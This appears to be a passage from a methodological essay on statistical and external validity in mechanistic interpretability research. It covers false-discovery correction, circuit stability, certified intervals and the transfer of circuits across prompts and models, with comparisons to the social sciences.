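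The reply works only for questions on which the explanations agree. In the example of the redundant heads, the circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B both have a faithfulness of 100%, and neither contains an unnecessary component. Both predict the model's normal answers. But a developer who wants to remove the behaviour and trusts the first circuit will ablate A and find that the behaviour remains.

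*Dead Salmons* therefore recommends reporting the whole class of explanations that fit, rather than one arbitrary member. Nobody can list every such explanation for a large model, but a researcher can repeat the search with different settings and collect the circuits it returns. If those circuits have different implications for the planned use, the next experiment should be one whose expected result depends on which circuit is correct. Here that means ablating A alone, then B alone, then both.

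## Put an error rate on the result

Suppose a researcher ablates one attention head on 100 prompts, and the model's preference for the right name falls by 4%. A second run on the same prompts will give 4% again, but the claim is about all sentences of this kind, and another 100 prompts might give 1% or 7%. The researcher may also have tried three metrics before settling on one, and may have picked this head because its effect was the largest among 144 heads. Statistical conclusion validity depends on whether the evidence still supports the effect and its size after accounting for the sample of prompts, the choice of metric and the search over heads.

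### False positives in a search

The demonstration in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* correlated many components of a random network with sentiment labels. Suppose such a search covers 12 layers with 50 components each, and none of the 600 components has any real relation to the labels. At the usual 5% level, about 30 of them will look significant (0.05 × 600). The chance of at least one false positive in *m* independent tests is

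1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>m</sup>,

which is 40% for 10 tests and more than 99.9% for one test on each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads.

A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 600 components would need a *p*-value below about 0.00008. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less, but it misses many weaker effects that are real. A Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected results. The researcher ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* for which

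*p*<sub>k</sub> ≤ (*k* / *m*) × *q*,

and accepts the first *k* results. Here *q* is the false discovery rate the researcher will tolerate. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence between them.

Suppose a researcher tests ten heads, with *q* and the significance level both at 0.05:

| Rank | *p*-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
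| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7 to 10 | above 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.035 to 0.050 |

Without a correction, six heads pass. With Bonferroni, two pass, and with Benjamini–Hochberg, five do. The third head's *p*-value is above its own limit, but the head still passes Benjamini–Hochberg because the fifth head's *p*-value is within its limit. The number *m* has to include every test the researcher ran. If these ten were the smallest *p*-values from a search of all 144 heads, none would pass under either correction.

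Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to control the false discovery rate for sparse autoencoder features. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the labels. Enkhbayar gave a classifier 512 features from Pythia-70M along with their knockoffs, and selected the features whose weights exceeded their knockoffs' by a large enough margin. For the sentiment of film reviews, this selected 129 features at a false discovery rate of 10%, so we should expect up to about 13 of them to be false.

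Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but this doesn't follow, because the test may have missed them. The guarantee also assumes that feature values roughly follow a bell curve, whereas a sparse autoencoder sets many of them to exactly zero. The test checks only whether a feature is associated with the labels, not whether the model uses it. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists multiple-testing methods for circuits among the things statisticians could still develop.

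### How much discovered circuits vary

Automated circuit discovery usually scores every connection, or edge, between components, averages each edge's score over a set of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, so patching each one on every prompt takes a lot of compute. Edge attribution patching instead estimates the effect of patching an edge by multiplying the difference in an activation between two inputs by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with that activation.

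Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the resulting circuits depend on the prompts. They studied GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on tasks involving indirect objects, subject-verb agreement and ranges of years. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, repeated circuit discovery on each, and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.56, at which two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8, or about 89% shared, for calling a circuit stable.

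Part of the variation comes from the prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. For the gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to a tenth of the standard deviation. But the method then uses a cut-off to include or exclude each edge, and a small error can move an edge across it.

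The method's settings also affected which circuit it found. Méloux and colleagues tried seven variants of the method on the instruction-tuned Llama. For ranges of years, six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, yet their overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. A circuit can also be fairly stable and still describe the model poorly. For subject-verb agreement, the circuits were more alike, with overlaps of at least 0.53, but they disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of prompts.

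In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) combined many such choices in a preregistered plan. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, 7,561 of 15,840 combinations of settings produced a circuit. Mahale converted each circuit into a standard statement about its size and whether it lay mostly in early, middle or late layers. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

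Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. The choice of evaluation metric affected the statements most and the random draw of prompts affected them almost not at all, so a bootstrap over prompts would have missed most of the uncertainty. *CIRCUS* (2026) proposes keeping only the edges that recur across many cut-offs, but this method provides no formal error rate.

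Circuits with different edges can share a mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using either common or rare tokens. The circuits had different edges but worked about equally well on each other's tokens. In four of the models, a shared core kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They report an 80% chance (statistical power) of detecting a real advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. They kept the discovery method fixed, which may be why their circuits were interchangeable when Mahale's were not.

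### Hypothesis tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests. Equivalence means that the circuit and the full model each outscore the other on about half the prompts. Independence means that, once the circuit is removed, the scores of the remaining model are unrelated to the full model's scores. Minimality means that removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant edge the researchers added at random.

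Two circuits that programmers had built into networks passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained networks, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the circuits for indirect objects and ranges of years failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and half from the year-range circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

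Failing one of these tests is more informative than passing it, because the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, and a circuit passes whenever the data are too weak to show otherwise. For example, Shi and colleagues treat a circuit as equivalent to the model if its chance of outscoring the model is between 40% and 60%. If the true chance were 25%, an exact test at the 5% level with 20 prompts would still pass the circuit more than three times in four. The Bonferroni correction for testing many edges also makes an unnecessary edge harder to detect. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a defect.

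They also designed two tests that assume the circuit fails unless the data show otherwise. To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit has to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. Showing this with a sample of 100 random circuits requires beating at least 96 of them. The circuits for indirect objects and years passed even when the random circuits were 90% as large as the model. So a circuit can be far better than chance but still not close to ideal, and a *p*-value means little unless the paper states the null hypothesis.

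### An interval that allows early stopping

A test gives a yes or no, but a researcher often wants to know how large an effect is. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals for patching scores and similar measures. The researcher first defines a score *Y* between 0 and 1. For patching, this is the share of the original output that the patch restores, with values below 0 clipped to 0 and values above 1 clipped to 1. Clipping can change the result. If a patch scores 1.5 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the rest, the average is 1 before clipping and 0.75 after it.

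Next, the researcher states which inputs *X* and interventions *I* the claim covers, and how to sample them. The quantity to estimate is the average score over both:

*θ* = E[*Y*(*X*, *I*)].

If the researcher fixes the number of runs *n* in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

average ± √(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*n*)),

where *δ* is the permitted chance of error. For 2,000 runs and a *δ* of 0.05, this is ±0.030. The guarantee no longer holds if the researcher watches the results come in and stops when they look good, because every look is another chance to be misled. Ten evenly spaced looks at an ordinary 5% test raise the rate of false positives to about 19%.

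A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every run, and with probability at least 1 − *δ* all of the intervals contain the true value. The simplest kind divides the permitted error among all possible sample sizes, so that the interval after *n* runs gets

*δ*<sub>n</sub> = 6*δ* / (π²*n*²).

These shares add up to *δ*, so the researcher can stop at any point. But the interval after 2,000 runs widens to ±0.070.

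Asiaee gets much narrower intervals from a method based on betting. For each possible value *m* of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the scores will differ from *m*. After *n* runs, the gambler has

(1 + *λ*₁(*Y*₁ − *m*)) × … × (1 + *λ*<sub>n</sub>(*Y*<sub>n</sub> − *m*)),

where each stake *λ* depends only on earlier scores. If *m* is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out any *m* against which the gambler reaches 20. When the scores vary little, wrong values drop out quickly. For circuits for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, the interval after 2,000 runs was about ±0.005.

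A researcher may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. The method allows this if some of the sampling still follows the original plan and each score has the weight

*w* = (planned probability of the intervention) / (actual probability).

An intervention with a planned probability of 1% that the researcher samples 5% of the time has a weight of 0.2, so the weighted average still estimates the original quantity. The weighting corrects only for the choice of interventions, so the guarantee no longer holds if the researcher starts writing prompts designed to break the circuit. A researcher who compares *K* circuits and reports the best should use *δ*/*K* for each.

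On the indirect-object task, patching a 13-head circuit restored 97.2% of the original output on average. The betting method needed 102 runs to establish that the true average was at least 90%, and the simpler method needed 1,875. Asiaee simulated a researcher who checked the interval every ten runs and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% intervals still contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 trials.

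### Circuits that survive edits to the data

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the instability of the circuit itself. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability *p*, runs an ordinary discovery method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if the share of runs that include it exceeds *τ*. If the share that exclude it exceeds *τ*, the method rules it out. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the component out. A Bonferroni correction can extend the 99.9% confidence level to all the components together.

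The guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing up to *r* examples. In a share *p*<sup>r</sup> of the runs, the random deletions remove all the edited examples, so the edits make no difference. They can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − *p*<sup>r</sup>. A share above *τ* remains a majority as long as *τ* − (1 − *p*<sup>r</sup>) is at least 0.5, which gives

*r* = ln(1.5 − *τ*) / ln *p*, rounded down.

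For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used a *p* of 0.6 and a *τ* of 0.95, so *r* is 1. The guarantee covers a change to one image out of 50.

The paper describes the certified circuit as provably unchanged by such edits, but its proof shows only that the majority vote stays the same. With these settings, one edit could reduce a component's share of the vote from just over 95% to just over 55%. The component would still have a majority but would miss the 95% threshold, so the method would abstain and drop it from the circuit.

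For language tasks, Anani and colleagues reached an *r* of 59 in a set of 100 prompts by setting *p* to 0.99. The average run then uses one prompt, and about 37% of runs use none (0.99 to the power of 100), so the votes are robust to edits partly because each run contains so little data to edit. The method does seem to remove unnecessary parts, since its circuit for indirect objects was as accurate as the ordinary one with 58% fewer edges. The guarantee doesn't extend to other metrics or discovery methods, and a component can be stable because every version of the dataset has the same flaw.

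### When the interval is around the wrong quantity

Patching only three name-mover heads restored 96.4% of the output in Asiaee's experiment, again with an interval of about ±0.005. The narrow interval supports the claim that restoring these heads restores the answer, but it doesn't show that they are the whole mechanism. In the published circuit, they perform only the last step. Asiaee accepts this limit and says the method solves estimation, not identification.

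A score also depends on the interventions. Asiaee compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits and tested it against the original by swapping hidden values between images. One compressed version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% when the chance was 50%. Both estimates are sound, but they measure agreement under different rates of swapping.

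The accuracy figures for certified image circuits don't account for false alarms. On a set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score for crocodiles. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would reveal any false alarms.

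The worse of two circuits can get the higher faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size from the same discovery method. In one group, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on held-out prompts in 24.4% of comparisons with resampling ablation and 46.2% with mean ablation. If the metric causes such a reversal, testing on more prompts will narrow the intervals but won't correct the ranking.

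## Find out how far the result carries

Asiaee's interval of ±0.005 applies to one model, one kind of sentence and one way of patching. The researcher has to repeat the experiment with reworded sentences to find out whether the same heads still matter, and with another model to find out whether it has such heads at all.

In 1982 Cronbach listed four things that can differ between a study and the situation where someone wants to use its result: units, treatments, outcomes and settings. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, a review for political scientists, add time and mechanisms. In one of their examples, an experiment in Liberia tests whether economic aid increases social trust, and someone wants to apply the result to an aid programme in Guinea.

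| Dimension | Liberian study and new use | In work on networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Individuals within villages; individuals within counties | Models, random seeds and training checkpoints |
| Treatments | Village-run development projects; direct support for a government's budget | Kinds and strengths of intervention |
| Outcomes | Trust that people report; trust measured by a game | Logit differences, accuracy or generated text |
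| Settings | Survey experiment in Liberia; field experiment in Guinea | Prompts, templates and earlier conversation |
| Time | 2000; 2020 | Later versions of a model and changes in how people use it |
| Mechanisms | Empowerment of women; empowerment of young people | The route through the network that produces the effect |

A study that tests one model on 10,000 prompts therefore has many settings but only one unit, and nobody has defined the population of models that the unit is supposed to represent. The dimensions can also interact. Findley and colleagues point out that the Liberian result might hold in a new year, or with a new measure of trust, but not with both. Similarly, a circuit might work on reworded prompts in GPT-2 Small and on the original prompts in GPT-2 Medium, but fail on reworded prompts in GPT-2 Medium.

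Changing the treatment and outcome can change the conclusion even when the subject is the same. Breen and Pan (2026), in *Bringing External Validity into Sociological Research*, describe a study of hiring in Milwaukee. Employers who read about a hypothetical applicant said they were equally likely to hire a Black or a white one. But when young men without criminal records applied for real jobs, 34% of the white applicants and 14% of the Black applicants got a callback. Similarly, if developers care about what a model writes, a researcher who measures steering by the probability of "yes" on multiple-choice questions may reach a conclusion that doesn't hold for the model's writing.

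### Generalising and transporting

Researchers generalise a result when they extend it from a sample to the population they sampled, and transport it when they extend it to a different population. If a researcher draws 200 requests at random from a company's support chats, the average effect on those requests generalises to the other chats, and a confidence interval or a resampling guarantee accounts for the uncertainty. Applying that average to legal questions or to the company's next model is transport, and no interval computed from the 200 requests accounts for the uncertainty that adds.

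Breen and Pan set three conditions for transporting an average effect. The treatment has to produce the outcome in the same way in both places. The researcher has to measure, in both places, everything that makes the effect larger or smaller. And among cases that are alike in these respects, the average effect has to be the same. The researcher can then reweight the result:

effect in the target = Σ (effect in group *g*) × (share of group *g* in the target).

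Suppose adding a refusal direction raises the refusal rate by 60 percentage points on short requests and 20 points on long ones. If 90% of the test prompts are short, the average effect in the test is 56 points. If only 30% of users' requests are short, the expected effect in use is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20, or 32 points. The test result is then 24 points too high for users' requests, even if the experiment's internal validity was perfect. Findley and colleagues call this kind of error sample selection bias.

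Reweighting works only if every group in the target population also appears in the study. Breen and Pan illustrate the method with a car maker that tests a training programme in one factory, finds that it helps older workers less, and adjusts the result for the ages of workers in a second factory. They ask for every age group in the first factory to appear in the second, but the calculation needs every age group in the second to appear in the first. Similarly, if the test prompts included no requests in French, the researcher has no estimate of the effect on French requests.

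Nobody can fully test these conditions, because an unmeasured property could always change the effect. Even when the model stays the same and only the prompts change, the treatment may work differently, because a model can use different mechanisms for different wordings.

### Reworded prompts and different circuits

Under the standard in *Mechanistic Validity*, an effect should shrink by no more than 30% on at least two variants of the prompts. A circuit for subject-verb agreement in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) did well on a similar test. Its sufficiency was 83% on the main template and 81% to 88% on the altered versions, except when an adverb came just before the verb. The circuit also worked on subjects and verbs that were not used to find it.

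Other circuits have generalized poorly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found separately for variants of the same task, such as indirect-object sentences with three people, often failed on other variants. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that agreement circuits in GPT-2 Small formed two clearly separate groups according to the template, and concluded that different templates trigger different circuits.

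The second finding depends on how little the circuits overlap, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges can share a mechanism. In their copying task, the model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated words, then A B C, and has to output D. They drew the words from four frequency bands and a mixed control, and extracted three circuits for each. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. New words from the same band therefore changed the circuit almost as much as words from a different band did.

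They then took the edges that appeared for only one band. These edges couldn't do the task alone. When the researchers added them to the edges common to all bands, the gain in accuracy on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band, depending on the model. Edges that carried out a computation specific to rare words should have helped mainly with rare words.

A test that could never detect two mechanisms would have given the same result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. The circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with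 the other.

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than the reverse. Circuits from the two rarer frequency bands were 92% accurate on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands were 72% accurate on the rarer words. The rare-word circuits were larger, which may explain the difference. The search also ignored token positions, so the test could not detect whether two bands used the same edge at different places in the sequence.

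*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* gives stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than the clusters in GPT-2 Small, because it tested one variant's circuit on another variant. But its main comparison limited circuits to 5% of the model's size, which may leave out parts of a shared mechanism. Repeating the test with larger circuits would help to distinguish between these explanations. The researcher should also keep only the connections that the search selected, because including others can make a poor circuit appear to transfer. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every connection leaving a selected component, the accuracy of the edges common to all bands rose by 22 to 85 percentage points.

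Overlap between circuits is more informative when the researcher knows how high it could be. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared circuits for reworded instructions with circuits from two halves of the same data. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, edge overlap was 74.9% between circuits for reworded instructions, 65% to 70% between circuits from the two halves, and less than 5% between random circuits. Rewording therefore made no more difference than a new sample. In *Query Circuits* (2025), which allowed 500 edges in each circuit for an indirect-object query, 66 edges appeared in the circuits for every paraphrase. Those 66 edges are a reasonable place to look for a common mechanism, though their presence in every circuit doesn't prove that they produce the model's behavior.

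### Stronger interventions and side effects

A researcher can vary the strength of an ablation by mixing a component's activation *h* with a replacement *h′*:

(1 − *λ*)*h* + *λh′*,

where *λ* is 0 for no change and 1 for full ablation. Pharmacologists call the resulting curve a dose-response curve. Mechanistic Validity wants an effect that rises steadily from a threshold, below which almost nothing happens, to a plateau, above which more strength adds little. In an invented example, a researcher ablates a supposed indirect-object circuit at five strengths and also measures the damage to subject-verb agreement.

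| Strength *λ* | Loss on indirect objects | Loss on agreement | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 1% | Too small to judge |
| 0.25 | 12% | 3% | 4.0 |
| 0.50 | 35% | 10% | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 56% | 24% | 2.3 |
| 1.00 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |

The first clear effect comes at an ablation strength of 0.25, where the selectivity ratio is 12/3, or 4. Mechanistic Validity rates a ratio between 3 and 5 as moderate and one between 1.5 and 3 as low. Going from 0.75 to full ablation adds 4 points to the loss on indirect objects but 16 points to the loss on agreement. Reporting only full ablation would make the circuit seem much less specific than it is at lower strengths.

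The ratio at the threshold is also the least certain, because it divides by a small number. If the 3% loss on agreement could be between 1% and 5%, the ratio could be between 12 and 2.4. Reporting the whole curve with intervals is therefore better than reporting one ratio. A fall in the curve at high strengths is worth reporting too, since it may mean that backup components have started to compensate.

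Some damage to other tasks is likely, because circuits share components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for pairs of tasks, including addition, multiple-choice questions and indirect objects. The core common to both tasks made up 38% to 61% of the total at a small circuit size with one discovery method, and 11% to 31% with another. Most of this core was MLPs, so a circuit with many MLPs is likely to have low selectivity. The choice of discovery method can also affect the ratio.

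For steering, the dose is the multiplier *α*. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings. Panickssery and colleagues reported that strengths of +1 and −1 lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by only a couple of percentage points, but that large strengths made the model's writing worse. Tan and colleagues found that a steering vector had a strong effect on some prompts but no effect, or the opposite effect, on others. The vectors also often worked poorly after minor rewording. The average curve can be smooth even when some prompts move the wrong way, so a researcher should report how many do at each strength.

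### The same mechanism in another model

Before looking for a circuit in a second model, a researcher has to decide what would count as finding it. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) lists five ways components of two models can correspond. They may do the same job (functional), lie at a similar depth (positional), appear at a similar point in training (developmental), interact with similar components (relational), or occupy a similar region of weight space (configurational).

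Trott tried this on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine random seeds for each of four Pythia sizes. Strong attention to the previous token tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, whatever the seed or size. The heads' positions varied, and in the smallest model they were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Larger models also had higher peak scores, but this may partly be because the peak is the highest score of any head and larger models have more heads (384 in Pythia-410M, 48 in Pythia-70M). Trott measured only what the heads attend to, so it is still untested whether they have the same effect on predictions.

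A researcher who searches hundreds of heads for five kinds of correspondence, and chooses the criterion afterwards, will almost always find a match. *Mechanistic Validity* recommends stating the criterion first, such as a Jaccard index of at least 0.4 between the two sets of components. That isn't enough, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so the researcher must also decide which head in one model corresponds to which in the other. If each circuit uses four of the twelve heads in a layer, some pairing gives a perfect overlap, whatever the heads do. *What, Where, and How* (2026) describes the same problem in sparse autoencoders, whose features have no built-in counterparts in another model's dictionary.

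The threshold also has to be one that a true match could reach. Repeated searches in Pythia-1.4B on words from the same band gave circuits with an average index of 0.385, so a threshold of 0.4 applied to edges would often reject a true match.

Induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, avoid most of these problems because they are defined by their behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) defines them by how they copy sequences. A researcher can score every head in any transformer on this copying without matching heads between models.

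Researchers have found induction heads in Pythia, Llama and several GPT models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranked the 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B by a measure not designed to find induction. The strongest induction head came third, and three other induction heads were in the top fifteen. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), small models with the GPT-2 and Llama 3 architectures learned an artificial copying task. Previous-token heads formed in the first layer and induction heads in the second, just as the loss fell. The task required copying, so this is better evidence about how the mechanism forms than about how common it is.

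The location of induction heads is less consistent. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studied a model whose attention heads read from a shared compressed vector. All five of its induction heads were in layer 12, whereas earlier work on standard designs had found them in several layers. The previous-token heads were in layers 1 to 5, so the two steps happened in the usual order. The compressed vector may force the induction heads into one layer, but this is still a hypothesis.

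Trott suggests that induction heads recur because repeated sequences help language models predict the next token, which is what they are trained to do. If so, induction heads are a poor guide to how often other mechanisms recur. Their role in learning from examples is also disputed. Olsson and colleagues argued that they account for much of a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes them from function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, although the two kinds are correlated. Finding induction heads in a new model therefore doesn't establish how that model learns from examples.

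### Comparing algorithms without naming them

The indirect-object circuit has carried over to some models but not others. Mechanistic Validity lists it as untested at other sizes and unmatched in other families, but researchers had already made both comparisons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites two studies from 2024. One found the same circuit in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. The other found that Pythia models of different sizes share a circuit, but not the one in GPT-2.

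Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first describing it. They alter components outside each model's circuit, which should produce variants that still use the same algorithm. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations. If the algorithms are the same, each should be closer about half the time. Each of *n* rounds makes one comparison for each model, and *s* counts how often the model's own variant is closer. The score is

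congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

In 10 rounds there are 20 comparisons. If a model's own variant is closer in 11 of them, congruity is 1 − |1.1 − 1|, or 0.9. If it is closer in 19, congruity is 0.1.

To check the method, Sun and Toneva hand-built transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, making 100 variants of each of six algorithms. The four algorithms that sort the list had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the two that count. For models identifying indirect objects, average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families and 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia.

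The result for real models fits the earlier circuit studies, but GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and design, either of which could make their activations less similar. The hand-built variants also had different architectures, so the method is less likely to be detecting only architecture. A more convincing test would use two trained models from different families that are known to share an algorithm. The method also requires a circuit for each model in advance, so an error in the circuit could produce variants that no longer use the original algorithm.

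Transfer would have a large practical benefit, because researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a bigger one. The evidence on transfer between model families is less encouraging. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits for tasks that combine several operations differed between architectures with about a billion parameters. If this also holds for the largest models, researchers will have to analyse each one separately. The paper suggests that broader regularities may still hold across models, for example that models made of many specialised subnetworks build these circuits on previous-token heads. This is still a hypothesis, and the paper examined only the final checkpoint of each model.

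### False or merely local

When a result fails to transfer, the researcher should first repeat the original experiment on new prompts of the original kind. If the effect disappears, the first result was probably luck or overfitting. If the effect remains, the researcher should check that the new test could have shown it. A second model that can't do the task won't have a circuit for it, and a steering vector may need a different strength in a model with larger activations. If the test was fair, the result holds in the original setting but doesn't extend to the new one.

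The claim built on the result may still be false. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which researchers edited a fact in a model, and the old answer returned when someone paraphrased the question. The edit changed the answer to the original wording, but the response to the paraphrase would refute a claim that the edit had changed the model's knowledge.

Sometimes a local result is enough. Breen and Pan give the example of how terrorism affected the Basque economy, a historical question that doesn't depend on what would happen in another region. Similarly, a developer investigating why a particular model gave a dangerous answer needs to explain only that case. But monitoring users' conversations requires a result that holds in new settings, so a lie-detection probe that fails under a new persona may be useless for monitoring, however well it works on the original prompts.

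Findley and colleagues see nothing wrong with a result that applies to only a few settings, provided that researchers identify and accurately report them. The agreement circuit has trouble with adverbs, so researchers could start by inserting other kinds of words before the verb to find out whether the circuit fails only with adverbs or whenever something separates the verb from the words the circuit was tested with.

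## Where the comparison with the social sciences fails

A circuit that stops working when an adverb is added to the sentence resembles a job-training scheme that works in one town but not in the next. Other comparisons with the social sciences are less exact, because some social science methods solve problems that don't arise with networks and others need data that can't be collected from networks.

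### The same input with and without the change

A child can't attend two schools at once, so nobody can observe how the choice of school affects one child. Random assignment gets around this by making two groups similar on average, so that comparing them gives an average effect. With a network, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an ablation and subtract one result from the other, so random assignment adds much less to internal validity.

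Paired runs also measure an intervention's effect on each prompt, which an average can hide. Suppose a steering vector raises a model's honesty score by 10 points on half of the prompts and lowers it by 10 on the rest. A randomised trial would find no average effect, and it couldn't identify the prompts on which the vector helped because it observes each case under only one condition.

Researchers still need to generate many texts under each condition if the model chooses its words partly at random, because two texts will then differ even without an intervention. Testing a claim about training, such as that computer code in the training data produces a certain circuit, requires at least two networks, and the difference between a single pair may depend on the random seed. Random selection is also useful for choosing prompts and attention heads for comparison.

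In networks, the intervention itself is a bigger problem for internal validity. An ablation can push activations out of their normal range, open a dormant pathway or trigger self-repair. Random assignment wouldn't help, because these are effects of the intervention, not differences between groups. Here, the effort a social scientist puts into finding a fair comparison group is better spent trying several kinds of intervention.

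### Full access without a single answer

Cognitive scientists turned to brain imaging partly because many explanations fit the same behaviour. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, interpretability researchers made a similar move from studying inputs and outputs to studying activations. They can record every activation, which gives them far better access than a brain scanner does. They can also easily build null models, such as untrained copies of a network, whereas no psychologist can produce a copy of a person who has never learned anything. These advantages help measurement validity most, and they make a missing baseline harder to excuse than in a study of people.

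Psychologists often explain correlated test scores by a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences all of them. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) gives an example of two models that predict the same correlations, although one has a single latent variable and the other has two. Testing more people would therefore not help to choose between the models. An intervention might distinguish them, and researchers can intervene on a network as many times as they like.

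Even so, several explanations can remain, as they did when Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in their XOR network. When that happens, the claim that one circuit is the cause lacks internal validity, and calling that circuit "the algorithm" lacks interpretive validity. A researcher can still claim whatever the remaining explanations have in common.

Researchers disagree about whether a network has a single true explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so a proposed explanation has something definite to match. *Dead Salmons* takes the pragmatic view that explanations are models, which we should judge by how well they support prediction and control. A claim to have found the one algorithm a network runs makes sense only on the first view.

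### Differences between people and structure within one person

Most psychological tests measure how people differ from one another. Borsboom and colleagues ask what it means to say that someone with John's level of intelligence has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. It could mean that John would get it right on 70% of attempts, or that 70% of people at his level would always get it right and the other 30% never would. A test that many people take once can't distinguish the two, so it shows very little about what happens within John.

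Typing shows how different the two levels can be. In *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024) point out that people who type faster usually make fewer errors, but making anyone type faster leads to more errors. In this invented example, three typists each copy a page at three speeds, measured in words per minute.

| Typist | Slow | Normal | Fast |
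|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 errors at 30 | 12 errors at 40 | 14 errors at 50 |
| B | 6 errors at 50 | 8 errors at 60 | 10 errors at 70 |
| C | 2 errors at 70 | 4 errors at 80 | 6 errors at 90 |

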